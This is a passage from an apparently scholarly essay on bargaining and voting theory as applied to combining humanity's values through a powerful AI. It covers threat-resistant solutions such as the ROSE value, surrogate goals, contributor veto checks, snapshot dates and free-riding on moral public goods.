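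Courts have found the distinction just as difficult. Elhauge discusses a 2012 US Supreme Court decision on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The federal government had threatened to withdraw existing Medicaid funds from states that refused to expand the programme. The court struck down the threat as coercive but admitted that it couldn't say exactly where encouragement becomes coercion. By Elhauge's test, the threat was coercive because the government would have kept paying if it had been unable to threaten the states.

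Elhauge rejects the philosopher Robert Nozick's approach of combining a prediction of what would happen with a moral judgment, because he thinks it muddles the results and even encourages immoral conduct. But a prediction alone can favour people who habitually behave badly. If a man who beats his neighbour every day offered to stop for payment, his offer would count as a warning rather than a threat, since he would otherwise have continued.

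Elhauge can set that case aside because beating people is already illegal, and his test applies only to threats of lawful action. He thus relies on the law for the moral judgments that his test leaves out. The designer of a bargain among all of humanity can't assume such a law, so she would have to write her own list of things nobody may do to others, such as dumping waste on their land. Counting only what people would do anyway seems the better rule for actions not on the list. It leaves L free to refuse to join but gives L nothing extra for abandoning a wall that L itself needs.

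Disputed rights will still cause trouble. When the investors stopped Argentina from paying its other creditors, those creditors saw it as damage, while the investors saw it as enforcing a clause that promised them equal treatment.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed a rule that doesn't require anyone to label an action as a threat. The ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", bases each party's share on what that party could get by acting before or after the others. For two parties who can make side payments, the rule works as follows.

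1. A coin toss decides who moves first.
2. The first mover chooses an action, expecting the other party simply to do whatever is best for itself in response. It pays that party just enough to respond in the way that maximizes their combined payoff.
3. The other party then offers to switch to the best plan available to the two of them. It guarantees the first mover as much as before and keeps the rest.
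4. Each party's ROSE value is its average over both results of the coin toss.

To apply this to L and R, suppose the first mover proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves. (This calculation is not Diffractor's.) If L moves first, R must get the 6 it could have alone, so L gets 4. If R moves first, L gets 2. L's average is 3, the same as under the Nash rule with a quiet exit.

Suppose L now has a button that destroys 5 of R's units whatever R does. If L moves first and presses it, R has only 1 unit alone, but the most they can produce together also falls from 10 to 5. L can still get no more than 4, so it gains nothing from the button.

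Diffractor proved that buttons like this never affect the ROSE value, regardless of the number of parties or how destructive the buttons are. Each party also gets at least what it could have guaranteed itself alone. An earlier version for more than two parties lacked this guarantee. In Diffractor's example, one of the parties is a bomb inside a house, and it will explode unless someone pays it a dollar. The earlier version gave the bomb less than it could get by exploding, so it would have exploded.

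The ROSE value is vulnerable to conditional threats, and most real threats are conditional. L offers to join for 9 units and threatens to obstruct only if R refuses. Refusing would leave R with only 1 unit, while the total with a deal is still 10, so L can get all 9 if it moves first. L gets 2 when R moves first, so its average is 5.5, which is more than the CoCo value.

| What L can do | L's CoCo value | L's ROSE value |
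|---|---|---|
| Leave quietly | 3 | 3 |
| Also destroy 5 of R's units, at no cost and whatever R does | 5.5 | 3 |
| Obstruct only if R refuses, leaving 1 each | 5 | 5.5 |
| Do far worse if R refuses, leaving L with 1 and R with −99 | 55 | 6 |

The bottom row shows the main advantage of the ROSE value. Under the CoCo value, R would owe L all 10 units plus 45 from elsewhere, and L could get more by inventing a worse threat. The ROSE value gives no party more than its best outcome in the original situation, which here is 10. L therefore gets at most 10 when it moves first and 2 when R does. The rule does poorly against moderate threats but limits the reward for extreme ones, which could matter a great deal if a party had a powerful AI of its own.

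Diffractor acknowledges the problem with conditional threats and leaves other questions open too. The proof that no other rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions covers only two-party cases where one party can do nothing except pay. Without side payments, there may be several ROSE solutions, and Diffractor hasn't proved that there is always at least one. Diffractor later reported finding a rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

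### A policy of refusing

R could also announce that it will never give L more because of a threat. If L believes this, it has nothing to gain by threatening and will settle for 3 units. If L obstructs anyway, R is left with 1 unit instead of the 5 it could have kept by giving in.

Refusing leaves R with 7 units if L backs down and 1 if L doesn't. Considering this threat alone, R should refuse only if the chance that L will back down is more than two in three. But if giving in would lead someone else to demand another 2 units, R would keep only 3 by giving in, so it should refuse if that chance is more than one in three. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that later demands can take much more from the victim than the original one. It also notes that publicly announcing a refusal to give in makes the refusal more believable, because whoever announced it would lose credibility by giving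 in.

L can use the same method. If both sides can read each other's plans perfectly, L might see that R will refuse, and drop its threat. But R might equally see that L has bound itself to obstruct, and give in. The essay finds no obvious solution even in this special case. Being the worse predictor may help, because a party that can't read the other side's plans can commit to a threat without adjusting to them. The better predictor will see the commitment and have to respond to it.

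A designer could commit all the delegates to refusing threats before any bargaining begins. She would still have to define a threat, because delegates who refuse too much will lose good deals. In a game of Chicken, for example, each driver could regard the other's insistence on going straight as a threat and refuse to give in, and they would crash.

Yudkowsky has suggested a softer policy of accepting an unfair demand only some of the time. If someone who should get half demands 60%, you agree with a probability just under five in six, so that on average they get slightly less than half. Suppose R thinks 3 units is a fair share for L, and L demands 5, with obstruction as the alternative. R would agree slightly less than half the time, so L would expect just under 3. If L asked for 3.5, R could agree almost 80% of the time. R therefore loses much less from an honest disagreement about what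 is fair than it would by always refusing, but if L insists on 5, obstruction still happens about half the time.

R might also threaten to retaliate. In the example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can destroy $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. If Bob is certain to respond by destroying $2,000 of hers, carrying out her threat would cost her $2,500. But retaliating costs Bob another $1,000, and if his threat fails to deter Alice, both of them lose more than they would have without it.

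### Making failed bargains less harmful

Safe Pareto improvements, an idea from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, are arrangements that guarantee each party does at least as well as it would have otherwise, even if nobody can estimate how the bargaining will go. They change what happens when the parties can't agree, without changing what the parties demand.

One form is a surrogate goal. Suppose that L could threaten to burn one of its own 2 units in public, and that R's negotiator had come to care about preventing this as much as about preventing obstruction. L would keep its bargaining power, and R would give in as often as before. But if the talks failed, L would burn the unit and have 1, as it would after obstructing, while R would have 6 instead of 1. If L had to burn slightly less than a unit, it would have a reason to prefer this threat to obstruction.

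*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) aims to make language-model agents respond the same way to the original threat and its substitute. The paper notes that surrogate goals, unlike a commitment never to give in, don't harm the threatener. The agent's owner also doesn't have to work out how strong each side's position is.

A surrogate goal works only if L believes that R has it. R has 5 units if it gives in and 6 if it lets L burn the unit, so R would be better off if its negotiator only pretended to have the goal. L will suspect this and may go back to threatening obstruction. A designer could give a delegate a surrogate goal that the other delegates can inspect, but a human president can't prove that she has acquired one.

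*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies parties that bargain through computer programs that can read one another's code. If bargaining fails, the programs try to renegotiate the outcome into one that is better for everyone. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party does at least as well as it would under the efficient agreement it likes least. One author later acknowledged a gap in the argument that each party would choose such a program, because the other party might have a reason to punish it for doing so.

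This guarantee would not protect R from obstruction, so L could keep all of its extra 2 units. If the parties can divide the 10 units in any way, the efficient agreement R likes least gives it nothing, which is less than the 1 unit it has left after obstruction. But the guarantee would rule out a war that left each side worse off than if it had surrendered completely, which makes it useful against the most destructive threats.

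Surrogate goals work because a party is willing to care about new things, but that willingness can also help L. If L came to enjoy R's failure so much that obstruction was worth 2.5 units to it, it would obstruct even if it couldn't make threats. Splitting the gains equally from a starting point of 2.5 for L and 1 for R would then give L 5.75. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* warns that starting from what parties would really do gives them an extra reason to change their preferences before bargaining begins, but doesn't consider this a very strong objection because parties probably already have reasons to misreport their preferences. The objection is more serious for an AI that acts on people's idealized values, since the AI could detect a false report but would find that L now sincerely wanted R to fail.

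## Telling a sincere objection from a tactic

Detecting false reports does not protect an AI from tactical objections, because a delegate can object tactically without lying. When R offers 3 units, L's delegate can truthfully say that it refuses, even if it is refusing only to get 3.5.

Delegates can't object tactically if the AI just calculates an outcome from everyone's values, because they never act. But Bostrom's delegates bargain and vote, and Yudkowsky expects some bargaining too. On Arbital, he argues that a vegan needn't seize control of the AI to protect animals, because a few people who strongly oppose hurting animals should prevail over a majority that gains little from hurting them, though she may have to use some of her "negotiating strength" on the issue.

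Idealization could make the delegates less tactical or more tactical. They are closer to the people they wish they were, and some people wish they were less grasping. Knowing one another's values would also make bluffing pointless. But each delegate is supposed to know everything the AI knows, including how the result would change if she objected. Even a delegate who wants nothing for herself might use that knowledge. The vegan's delegate, for example, might think it wrong to accept less for animals than she could get by holding out.

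The rules in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay would encourage her, because they make it easier to block agreement than to create it and give more weight to wishes backed by strong emotions or a settled philosophy.

As a safeguard, the essay also says that a person's volition should include only the desires she would want it to include. In one example, Fred decides to murder Steve and justifies it by saying that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. It predicts that Fred would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded, so it leaves the decision out. The same method could expose a delegate who claims to be acting on principle when she really wants a larger share. But the AI would discard her demand only if she would disown it on reflection, and the vegan's delegate might be proud of her demand.

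A designer could look for tactics more directly. If L's delegate refuses 3 units, the AI can rerun the model with the delegate certain that no better offer will come and that the alternative is to leave with 2. If the delegate now accepts, the refusal was a tactic. No human negotiator can run this test on an opponent. But the test only reveals motives. Someone who finds 3 units so insulting that he would rather leave passes it, and his objection gets the others to concede just as much as a successful bluff would.

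### The contributors' yes-or-no vote

Arbital describes in detail a check meant to keep tactics out of an extrapolation. Extrapolated versions of the project's contributors vote yes or no on the result of extrapolating everyone. If they reject it, they vote on a fallback that leaves out people's uncaring decision-making. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down, and the living contributors rethink the project or follow a course they agreed on beforehand.

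The AI deletes strategic thoughts at each stage. It deletes any worry about the coming check while it extrapolates everyone, and again while it prepares the fallback. When the contributors vote, it deletes their hopes that the fallback, or rebuilding the system, would be better.

To see why worries about the check matter, suppose that L is the contributors and R is everyone else, and that after a rejection they separate, leaving L with 2 units and R with 6. If nobody thought about the check, everyone's result would give L 3 units. If the delegates know that L will reject anything below 3.9, they have reason to give L 3.9, since R would still have 6.1 instead of the 6 it would have after a rejection. L would gain 0.9 units without rejecting anything.

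Yudkowsky calls this kind of effect a "UDT influence", after updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that works out best given how others will respond when they predict it. If the delegates are indifferent to the check, L's policy doesn't affect what they propose.

Limiting L to a yes or no also keeps it from raising its own share. If L could amend the result, it could raise its share from 3 units to 3.9, and R would still do better than by separating. With only a yes or no, L has to choose between 3 units and the 2 it would get by separating, so it approves. It can still reject a result that gives it 1.

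A series of vetoes, however, works much like a right to amend. If L expects the fallback to give it 3.8 units, it will reject a result that gives it 3. Yudkowsky therefore wants the contributors to judge whether a result is good enough ("satisficing") rather than whether it is the best available.

The filter in the fallback has a different justification, which Yudkowsky describes as poetic justice. Suppose Alice, who didn't contribute, demands that the AI include the part of her that would trample on everyone else if it could. She is asking others for consideration that this part of her would never show them. If acting unilaterally is acceptable, they may leave that part out without her consent. The AI includes it the first time and removes it only if the contributors reject the result.

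No such filter applies to the contributors' own vote, which is a serious weakness. The AI deletes their hopes of a better alternative but not their selfishness. If they sincerely consider it horrible to have no more influence than anyone else, they will reject a fair result, and the AI will find no tactic to delete. Living contributors could also bargain after a shutdown, since nobody deletes anything from their minds. They would have less to bargain about if everyone had already agreed on what to do next.

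### Deleting a tactic without deleting a value

These deletions can do harm because people's strategic reasons are often not separate from their values. Inés, the nurse, might approve a painful treatment if nothing gentler existed but refuse it if a gentler one was available. She would refuse because the pain was unnecessary, not as a bargaining tactic. If the AI deleted all her thoughts about the gentler treatment, it would get her approval for something she sincerely opposes.

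The contributors could be in the same position. They might tolerate a future in which a disease kills a million people a year if nobody could prevent the deaths, but find it appalling if a slightly different plan would prevent them. Yudkowsky asks the AI to delete only strategic considerations about the alternatives, which allows objections like Inés's. But the AI would have to distinguish "this plan is cruel, because a better one exists" from "we should reject this plan, because we would get a better one", and one person can easily think both.

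Deleting worries about the check is cruder. One person might worry because he hopes to slip something past the contributors. Tomasz, the monk, might worry because he thinks it unjust for a small group to have a veto over eight billion people. The AI would delete both the tactical worry and the principled one, and nobody in the extrapolation could object to the contributors' power.

The AI would do better to leave Tomasz's principle alone and remove only his knowledge that this particular result faces a vote. He could then still favour a future in which no small group has a veto. This would change one of his beliefs instead of one of his values, though it creates problems of its own.

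### Delegates who believe in a lottery

The delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament also falsely believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, when the option with the most votes will win. Newberry and Ord concede that delegates in a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time.

Deceiving delegates about the voting rule seems fine when they represent moral theories, because a theory has no memories that could reveal the rule. But an idealized person starts with the living person's memories and is supposed to know far more than she does. To deceive her, the AI would have to remove the voting rule from its model of her mind, along with everything from which she could work it out. It would then learn what she would want if she knew almost everything but was wrong about how her vote counts.

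The members of a majority would have the best reason to complain. Suppose 51 delegates offer the other 49 a compromise because they fear a 49% chance of losing, when in fact they were certain to win. A living person in the majority could say that her delegate would never have agreed if it had known this, and CEV is supposed to act on what she would want if she knew more.

Consent would answer part of this complaint. A patient who joins a blind trial agrees not to know which pill she is taking, so the doctors don't wrong her by not telling her. People could similarly agree to have delegates who are mistaken about the voting rule, and they would agree most readily while they don't know whether they will be in a majority. But small children cannot consent, and someone who is sure that most people share her religion has good reason to refuse.

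People who learn the rule in advance could also defeat it. Suppose 51% of humanity vows never to compromise with the rest, knowing that the largest vote will win. Their delegates believe the lottery will decide the outcome and expect to lose 49% of the time, but they keep the vow and win everything. The false belief protects the minority only if the majority's delegates are free to compromise.

A designer who wanted to avoid the deception could actually hold the lottery. If every delegate votes for the same compromise, the lottery adds no risk, because the compromise wins whichever vote the AI draws. But if 3% of the delegates hold out for something else, there is a 3% chance that their choice decides humanity's future. That risk might be acceptable if everyone were exempt from harm, but not if the holdouts had hostile preferences and the AI could act on them.

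### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Newberry and Ord suggest that stipulating ignorance could also avoid the incentive most voting systems give people to misrepresent what they want. Suppose nine delegates choose among three plans, and the plan with the most votes wins. Four want plan A, three want B, and two want C but prefer B to A. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins, but the two who want C can get B instead by voting for it. If they didn't know this would work, they would have no reason to do it.

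Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this weakness is almost universal. Their theorem concerns rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. Lecture slides by Shah, of the University of Toronto, define three properties that such a rule could have:

- It is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting her ranking.
- It is onto if every option wins for some set of rankings.
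- It is nondictatorial if no voter always gets her favourite option.

With three or more options, no rule can have all three properties. It is easy to make a rule strategyproof if it can lack one of the others. For instance, it could always pick the same option or always pick the same voter's favorite.

Endriss (2019), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, notes that the theorem does not apply to choices between two options, or to random procedures, some of which might be strategyproof. In a majority vote between two options, voting for the one you like less can only hurt you. In a lottery over votes, your vote matters only if the AI draws it, and then it decides the outcome, so your best vote is for your favourite unless you have made a deal. A delegate who believes that Newberry and Ord's lottery will decide the outcome will therefore tend to vote honestly, but only until they learn that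 the real rule is a plurality vote, to which the theorem does apply.

Although each vote in the contributors' check is between two options, the whole procedure has three possible outcomes: everyone's result, the fallback and a shutdown. A contributor who likes the fallback best may reject an acceptable result to get it. The check therefore depends heavily on deleting thoughts about the fallback, because deleting them turns the procedure back into separate choices between two options.

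The theorem still applies to an AI that reads people's rankings directly instead of relying on ballots. If a voter would gain by reporting a different ranking, she would gain just as much, judged by her present values, by actually coming to hold that ranking. So under any nondictatorial rule that doesn't use chance and can select any of three or more options, there are situations in which somebody has a reason to change her values before the AI reads them.

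### Changing one's values in advance

L can gain in this way without coming to enjoy R's failure. Suppose L expects 3 units and trains itself to find anything below 3.5 so humiliating that it would rather leave with 2. R agrees to give L 3.5, because that leaves R with 6.5 units and R would have only 6 without L. But if R trains itself to feel the same way about anything below 7, a deal would require 10.5 units and they have only 10. They separate with 2 and 6, because at least one of them sincerely prefers this to any available deal.

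Most people can't change their feelings at will, and idealization might undo the change if they did. Someone who knew herself perfectly would see why she had adopted her new conviction and might drop it. Yudkowsky also imagines Fred refusing to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong. Yet Fred would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled, and his 2004 rules give muddled opposition less weight. L's vow to refuse anything below 3.5 might also count as muddled if L would be furious to end up with 2.

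A conviction that has taken hold is harder to undo. A man might join a religion for the bargaining strength it gives him, come to love it, and on reflection be grateful that he joined. The designer also can't simply ignore vows. If Tomasz has vowed to let himself age, that vow may be one of the most carefully considered decisions of his life.

People can also shape one another's values. A sect might spend twenty years teaching children that compromise is shameful. The children would sincerely believe it, so the AI would find no tactical motive in their minds.

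Someone who controlled enough computers might not need to change anyone's values. In the story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Dr. Evil learns in 2045 that his rivals will run CEV in a week, giving every human being equal weight. He copies his mind into a computer and makes a trillion copies of it. In case the AI would treat identical copies as one person, he gives each a unique experience, but they are still similar enough that he can compress them to fit into his storage. The rest of humanity then has less than 1% of the weight.

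### Choosing a snapshot date

A designer could defend against all of this by using the people and values of a fixed earlier date. One commenter on the story suggests the population of the year 2000, then asks why the groups that grew fastest between 1900 and 2000 should benefit. The commenter can't see where to stop, or why Dr. Evil's gain is less legitimate than the earlier ones.

Another commenter replies that Dr. Evil increased his numbers on purpose, and that society generally treats deliberate acts differently. A critic objects that groups have also gained by killing others, yet nobody proposes adding the descendants the Carthaginians would have had if Rome had not wiped them out. The reply is that the Romans were not trying to affect CEV.

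Discounting only deliberate manipulation would miss accidental cases, however. In another commenter's example, a scientist who has never heard of CEV copies himself into trillions of branches, each of which examines one hypothesis, and plans to merge or discard them when he has the answer. If CEV ran while he was working, he could outvote humanity by accident. A fixed date would exclude his copies whatever he intended.

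The same commenter considers replacing actual people with all the people who could have existed, which would make copying pointless. The story's author replies that this requires a definition of a human mind that covers minds nobody has ever had. If the designers define it by closeness to a prototype, they can get any result they like by choosing the prototype. If they use the average of existing people, Dr. Evil's copies would dominate it.

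One of the better suggestions is to fix the base at the date CEV was first proposed, since nobody could have manipulated the base before then. Yudkowsky's essay dates from 2004, so this would leave out everyone born since, some of whom are already adults. Yudkowsky's reasons for including small children, such as the fact that they will live in the resulting future, apply equally to people born after 2004.

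The designer could use separate dates for people and values. The base could include everyone alive when the AI runs, with any copies made after 2004 sharing the original person's weight. The AI would then use the values that people had in 2004, if they were old enough to have any. It would have to reconstruct those values from records and from what people are like now, which would probably work better for someone who kept a diary.

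An early snapshot date would also discard some sincere changes of mind. Suppose a woman gives up meat after that date because she learns how farmers keep pigs. The AI asks what she would have wanted if she had known more, so it should be able to predict this change from her earlier values, and she loses nothing. But suppose another woman changes her view of what matters after her child dies. If no amount of information or argument would have led her earlier self to the same view, the AI will act on values she no longer has.

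How often this would happen depends on how well extrapolation works. Arbital asks what the ancient Greeks could have done if they had built such an AI, when they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky offers CEV as the answer. If extrapolation could correct an error that large, starting from people's values of twenty years ago should make little difference. If the date mattered a lot, people would have good reason to fight over it and to doubt that the AI was finding what they would want on reflection.

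The designer could soften the rule by starting from the early snapshot and adding all later changes except those people made to affect the result. The AI would respect the bereaved mother's new values and ignore L's new pride. It would still count what the sect's children had learned about compromise, because they weren't trying to affect the result, and leaving out their values would punish them for what the adults did.

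## People who are exempt but still benefit

A person can leave for sincere reasons and still gain at the expense of those who stay. Tomasz, the monk, refuses the anti-ageing treatment because of his vow. But if everyone else gives up some resources to prevent epidemics, his monastery becomes safer too, even though he contributed nothing.

People can contribute things other than money to a combination of values. Suppose the AI can do a limited amount and each person is entitled to an equal share of it. Inés, the nurse, could use her whole share for her own wishes. If she joins, she gives up part of it, or part of her say over how the AI uses the rest, for aims that other people also value. Someone with a full exemption keeps their whole share.

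How much a person loses by opting out depends on what the others can withhold from her. They can stop providing services such as medical care or the AI's advice, but they can't exclude a single household from peace or from protection against an asteroid. They also can't deny her the end of a practice she considers wrong. If she wants factory farming to end, she gets what she wants when it ends, whoever brought it about.

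### Moral public goods

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is about moral public goods such as the end of factory farming, which many people want for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to pay for alone. Forethought expects these goods to matter most if people come to own distant galaxies they will never visit, because what happens there would do little for them personally.

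In its main example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally. Each person can buy basics such as food and shelter, which are worth less to her the more she has. She can also buy a private good, such as simulations of herself, or contribute to a good that everyone values, such as new civilizations full of flourishing people. If x is her spending on basics, y her spending on the private good and g everyone's total spending on the shared good, her utility is

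√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

A dollar of the private good is therefore worth 5 billion times as much to her as a dollar of the shared good. If people decide separately, they spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on private goods and nothing on the shared good. If they agree to contribute together, every other person gives a dollar for each dollar she gives. The resulting $10 billion of the shared good is worth twice as much to her as a dollar of the private good. They then spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on the shared good.

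The formula gives her a utility of 260 without the agreement, 505 with it, and 755 if she leaves while everyone else keeps to it. Forethought doesn't calculate how well each person does.

These results depend heavily on people's preferences. Forethought notes that people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If that continued, an agreement that multiplied the effect of each dollar would not raise contributions. People might also agree on a bad aim, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, and the agreement would then pay for more punishment.

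### Ten people with one unit each

Suppose ten people have 1 unit each, and every unit contributed gives each of the ten 0.3. If all ten contribute, each ends up with 3. If one leaves, he keeps his own unit and still gets 0.3 from each of the other nine contributions, so he has 3.7 and the others have 2.7. If everyone leaves, each has 1.

As long as the others keep contributing, a person gains 0.7 by leaving, because he saves 1 and loses only the 0.3 his own unit would have given him. If he leaves, the other nine lose 2.7 between them, so they would rather pay him 0.7 to stay. But all ten can make the same demand, and if they all do, nobody is left to pay them.

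Now suppose that members contribute only when this makes them better off as a group. If all k members contribute, each has 0.3k. If they all stop, each has 1. The group therefore needs at least four members for contributing to make them better off.

| Members | Each member has | Each outsider has | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 (nobody contributes) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 18 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
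| 9 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 28 |
| 10 | 3 | – | 30 |

If there are five members, one can leave and go from 1.5 to 2.2, because the other four will keep contributing. If there are four, a member who leaves drops from 1.2 to 1, because the remaining three would get only 0.9 each by contributing, so they stop. Membership is therefore stable at four, and the group gets 18 units out of a possible 30.

The example has no rule for who contributes. The first six people to leave have 2.2 each, and the four who didn't leave in time have 1.2 each. Someone who would want to sign last under a unanimity rule would want to leave first in this example, perhaps before finding out whether the plan was good.

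The 10 billion people in Forethought's example are in a similar position. They gain by contributing together only if more than 5 billion take part. With just over 5 billion members, each member would have about 260, hardly more than with no agreement, while each outsider would have about 500.

### Joining as a choice

Economists had already designed rules that would get people to pay efficiently for a public good, but they assumed that everyone had to take part. *A Voluntary Participation Game with a Non-excludable Public Good* (Saijo and Yamato 1999) dropped this assumption. In its game, people first decide whether to join, and the members then apply the rule, knowing who has joined. In some cases, full membership cannot last because somebody does better by staying out. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato 2008) extended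 this result to people with different incomes and preferences.

They also worked out how many others would have to leave with a person before she regretted leaving. Under one common assumption about preferences, someone in a group of ten still gains if five others leave with her, and someone in a group of 1,000 still gains if 631 others do. In the example with 1 unit each, the limit is two. Leaving with two others gives her 3.1, but leaving with three gives her 2.8, less than the 3 she had.

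This comparison matters if people reason alike. Forethought discusses cooperation between distant civilizations whose members treat their own choices as evidence of what similar minds will choose. A delegate who reasoned this way would stay if she thought that at least three of the other nine would leave if she did. Idealized delegates in a single model might well be similar enough for this to work. But her leaving would not cause the others to leave, so a delegate who considers only the effects of her choice would still leave.

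Treaties raise the same problem, because no outside authority can make a country join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studied which agreements could survive without such an authority. A survey published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes an earlier example of Barrett's in which ten identical countries can reduce pollution. With no agreement, each country gets 3,800. Three countries can sustain an agreement that gives them 4,600 each and the other seven 6,200 each. A fourth country would get only 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. The agreement raises the total from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

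In Barrett's model, member countries do more when another country joins and less when one leaves. This cutback punishes the country that left, and the threat is credible because doing less is then in the remaining members' own interest. But in a large group, one departure changes the members' best policy very little, so the punishment is too small to deter it.

In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested this prediction on students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could join a coalition whose members had to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole. The theory predicted three members, and on average 3.5 joined. These groups achieved 24% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 21% when there was no coalition and everyone chose how much to give.

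Halving the members' obligations should have attracted six members, but only 3.2 joined on average. Average membership rose to 5.1 when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. When all ten people had to take part in setting this minimum, they achieved 47% of the possible gain, and 58% in the last five rounds. So giving people a say in the terms helped, and it helped more when nobody could leave.

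People may also free-ride less than the theory predicts. In *Non-Excludable Public Good Experiments* (Saijo, Yamato and Yokotani, 2003), subjects played in pairs and could each commit to contributing nothing, but fewer did so as the rounds went on. Relying on this among billions of people who never meet would be risky.

### Withholding services and charging leavers

The members can make leaving less attractive by withholding services from people who leave. Suppose a third of the benefit in the ten-person example consists of services that only members receive. Someone who leaves alone then keeps his own unit and gets 0.2 from each of the other nine contributions, for a total of 2.8, which is less than the 3 he would have if he stayed. The others can therefore persuade him to stay even though they can't withhold most of the benefit.

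The members' threat to withhold services from an exempt person works only if they would carry it out. Refusing him a vaccine, for example, would be foolish if he could then infect them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers using trade restrictions to make countries take part in a climate treaty, but warns that strong restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Legitimacy is a bigger problem when people depend on the AI for food and basic medical care, so the members should withhold only extra services that their contributions pay for.

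Another remedy is to let people leave but have them keep contributing. A leaver who still gives his unit has 3, the same as he would have had as a member, so he gains nothing by threatening to go. Someone who wants to leave for another reason still can. Tomasz, for example, could refuse the treatment and still pay towards preventing epidemics. A reduced contribution would shrink the free-rider's gain but not eliminate it. If leavers gave half a unit, a lone leaver would have 3.35.

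This is close to Forethought's recommendation of a government that taxes people for shared aims they have voted for. Forethought admits that a minority would then pay for goods it doesn't care about. A charge on leavers also lets the majority exploit them by inventing expensive shared aims after they have gone. The exit terms should therefore specify in advance which aims leavers must pay for, and never charge them more than members pay.

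### Pledges and minimum membership

People who don't want a government to tax them could instead make pledges that take effect only if enough others sign. This protects each signer from paying alone, but it doesn't remove the temptation to let others reach the required number.

Forethought models a contract under which each signatory pays $1 if at least 90% of people sign, and nobody pays if fewer do. With 1,000 people who value a dollar of the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves, the contract takes effect about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.001%, the contract takes effect only 0.001% of the time, even though each signatory would get $900 of benefit for $1 if it did. If the same 100 million people valued the shared good at 0.1%, the benefit would be $90,000 and the contract would take effect 99% of the time. Paying signatories a little if the contract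 fails hardly helps, because the people who don't sign are hoping it will succeed.

An AI that knew everyone's values could offer the contract only to those who would gain from it, and require all of them to sign. But anyone who expected such an offer could gain by ceasing to care about the shared good beforehand. The AI would then leave him out, and he would get the good he used to want without giving anything up. Forethought suggests offering the contract to everyone who has ever cared about the good, so that changing one's values would only make the contract fail. The AI would have to commit to this before people changed their values, but they would have reason to change them first. An early snapshot date for values would help, though it would have the same drawbacks here as elsewhere.

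A minimum membership works like a conditional pledge. If the ten people abandon the project unless all of them join, each person must choose between 3 and 1, so they all join. Some projects have a natural minimum. Deflecting an asteroid halfway, for example, helps no one. According to Nishimura and Shinohara (2006), an efficient level of participation can be stable for all-or-nothing goods, but full participation isn't stable for goods that people can provide in any amount. Moral public goods are mostly of the second kind. Each animal that people spare counts for something, so the members will be tempted to go ahead even if some people don't join.

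If they would go ahead anyway, the minimum no longer deters people from refusing. Suppose nine people have joined and the tenth refuses. The nine would each get 2.7 by continuing and 1 by giving up, so they continue. The ninth could have refused for the same reason, and so could the eighth, and so on until only four were left.

If the minimum is firm, each member becomes pivotal and can hold out for payment. With a minimum of m, the other m − 1 members each have 0.3m if the last member joins and 1 if he doesn't, so he can demand up to (m − 1)(0.3m − 1) from them.

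| Minimum membership | Each member has | Total for all ten people | Most that the last member could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 18 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 22 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 26 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 18 |

Raising the minimum from four to ten adds 12 units to the total and multiplies the most a holdout could demand by thirty. A slightly lower minimum would weaken holdouts, as the 80% rule did. But if nine people were willing to join and the project needed only eight, each would hope to be the one who wasn't needed.

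Experiments suggest that a high minimum can work in small groups whose members can't demand payment. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, put students in groups of four and varied the number who had to join. Groups reached an agreement 57% of the time when all four had to join and 44% of the time when three were enough, a difference that could be due to chance. Average contributions fell from 13.6 to 9.3 out of 20 under the lower minimum, which gave each student a reason to leave the work to the other three.

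Larger groups succeed much less often. In an experiment reported in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025), people first volunteered to commit their contributions, and all the volunteers then had to approve going ahead. Groups of four succeeded in 41% of rounds, groups of eight in 15% and groups of twelve in 11%. About a fifth of people always voted against going ahead when most but not all of the group had volunteered. At least one such person was in 42% of the groups of four and 90% of the groups of twelve.

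The game gave these people no way to ask for payment. They may simply have disliked paying to benefit others who didn't pay, and their refusals put little pressure on those others. After a failed vote, a person who had stayed out changed her mind 45% of the time in groups of four but only 28% in the larger groups.

### Whether leavers owe anything

Charging leavers avoids these difficulties, but it needs a moral justification. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play. On this view, the man who has 3.7 because nine others paid is treating them unfairly, even though he has broken no promise.

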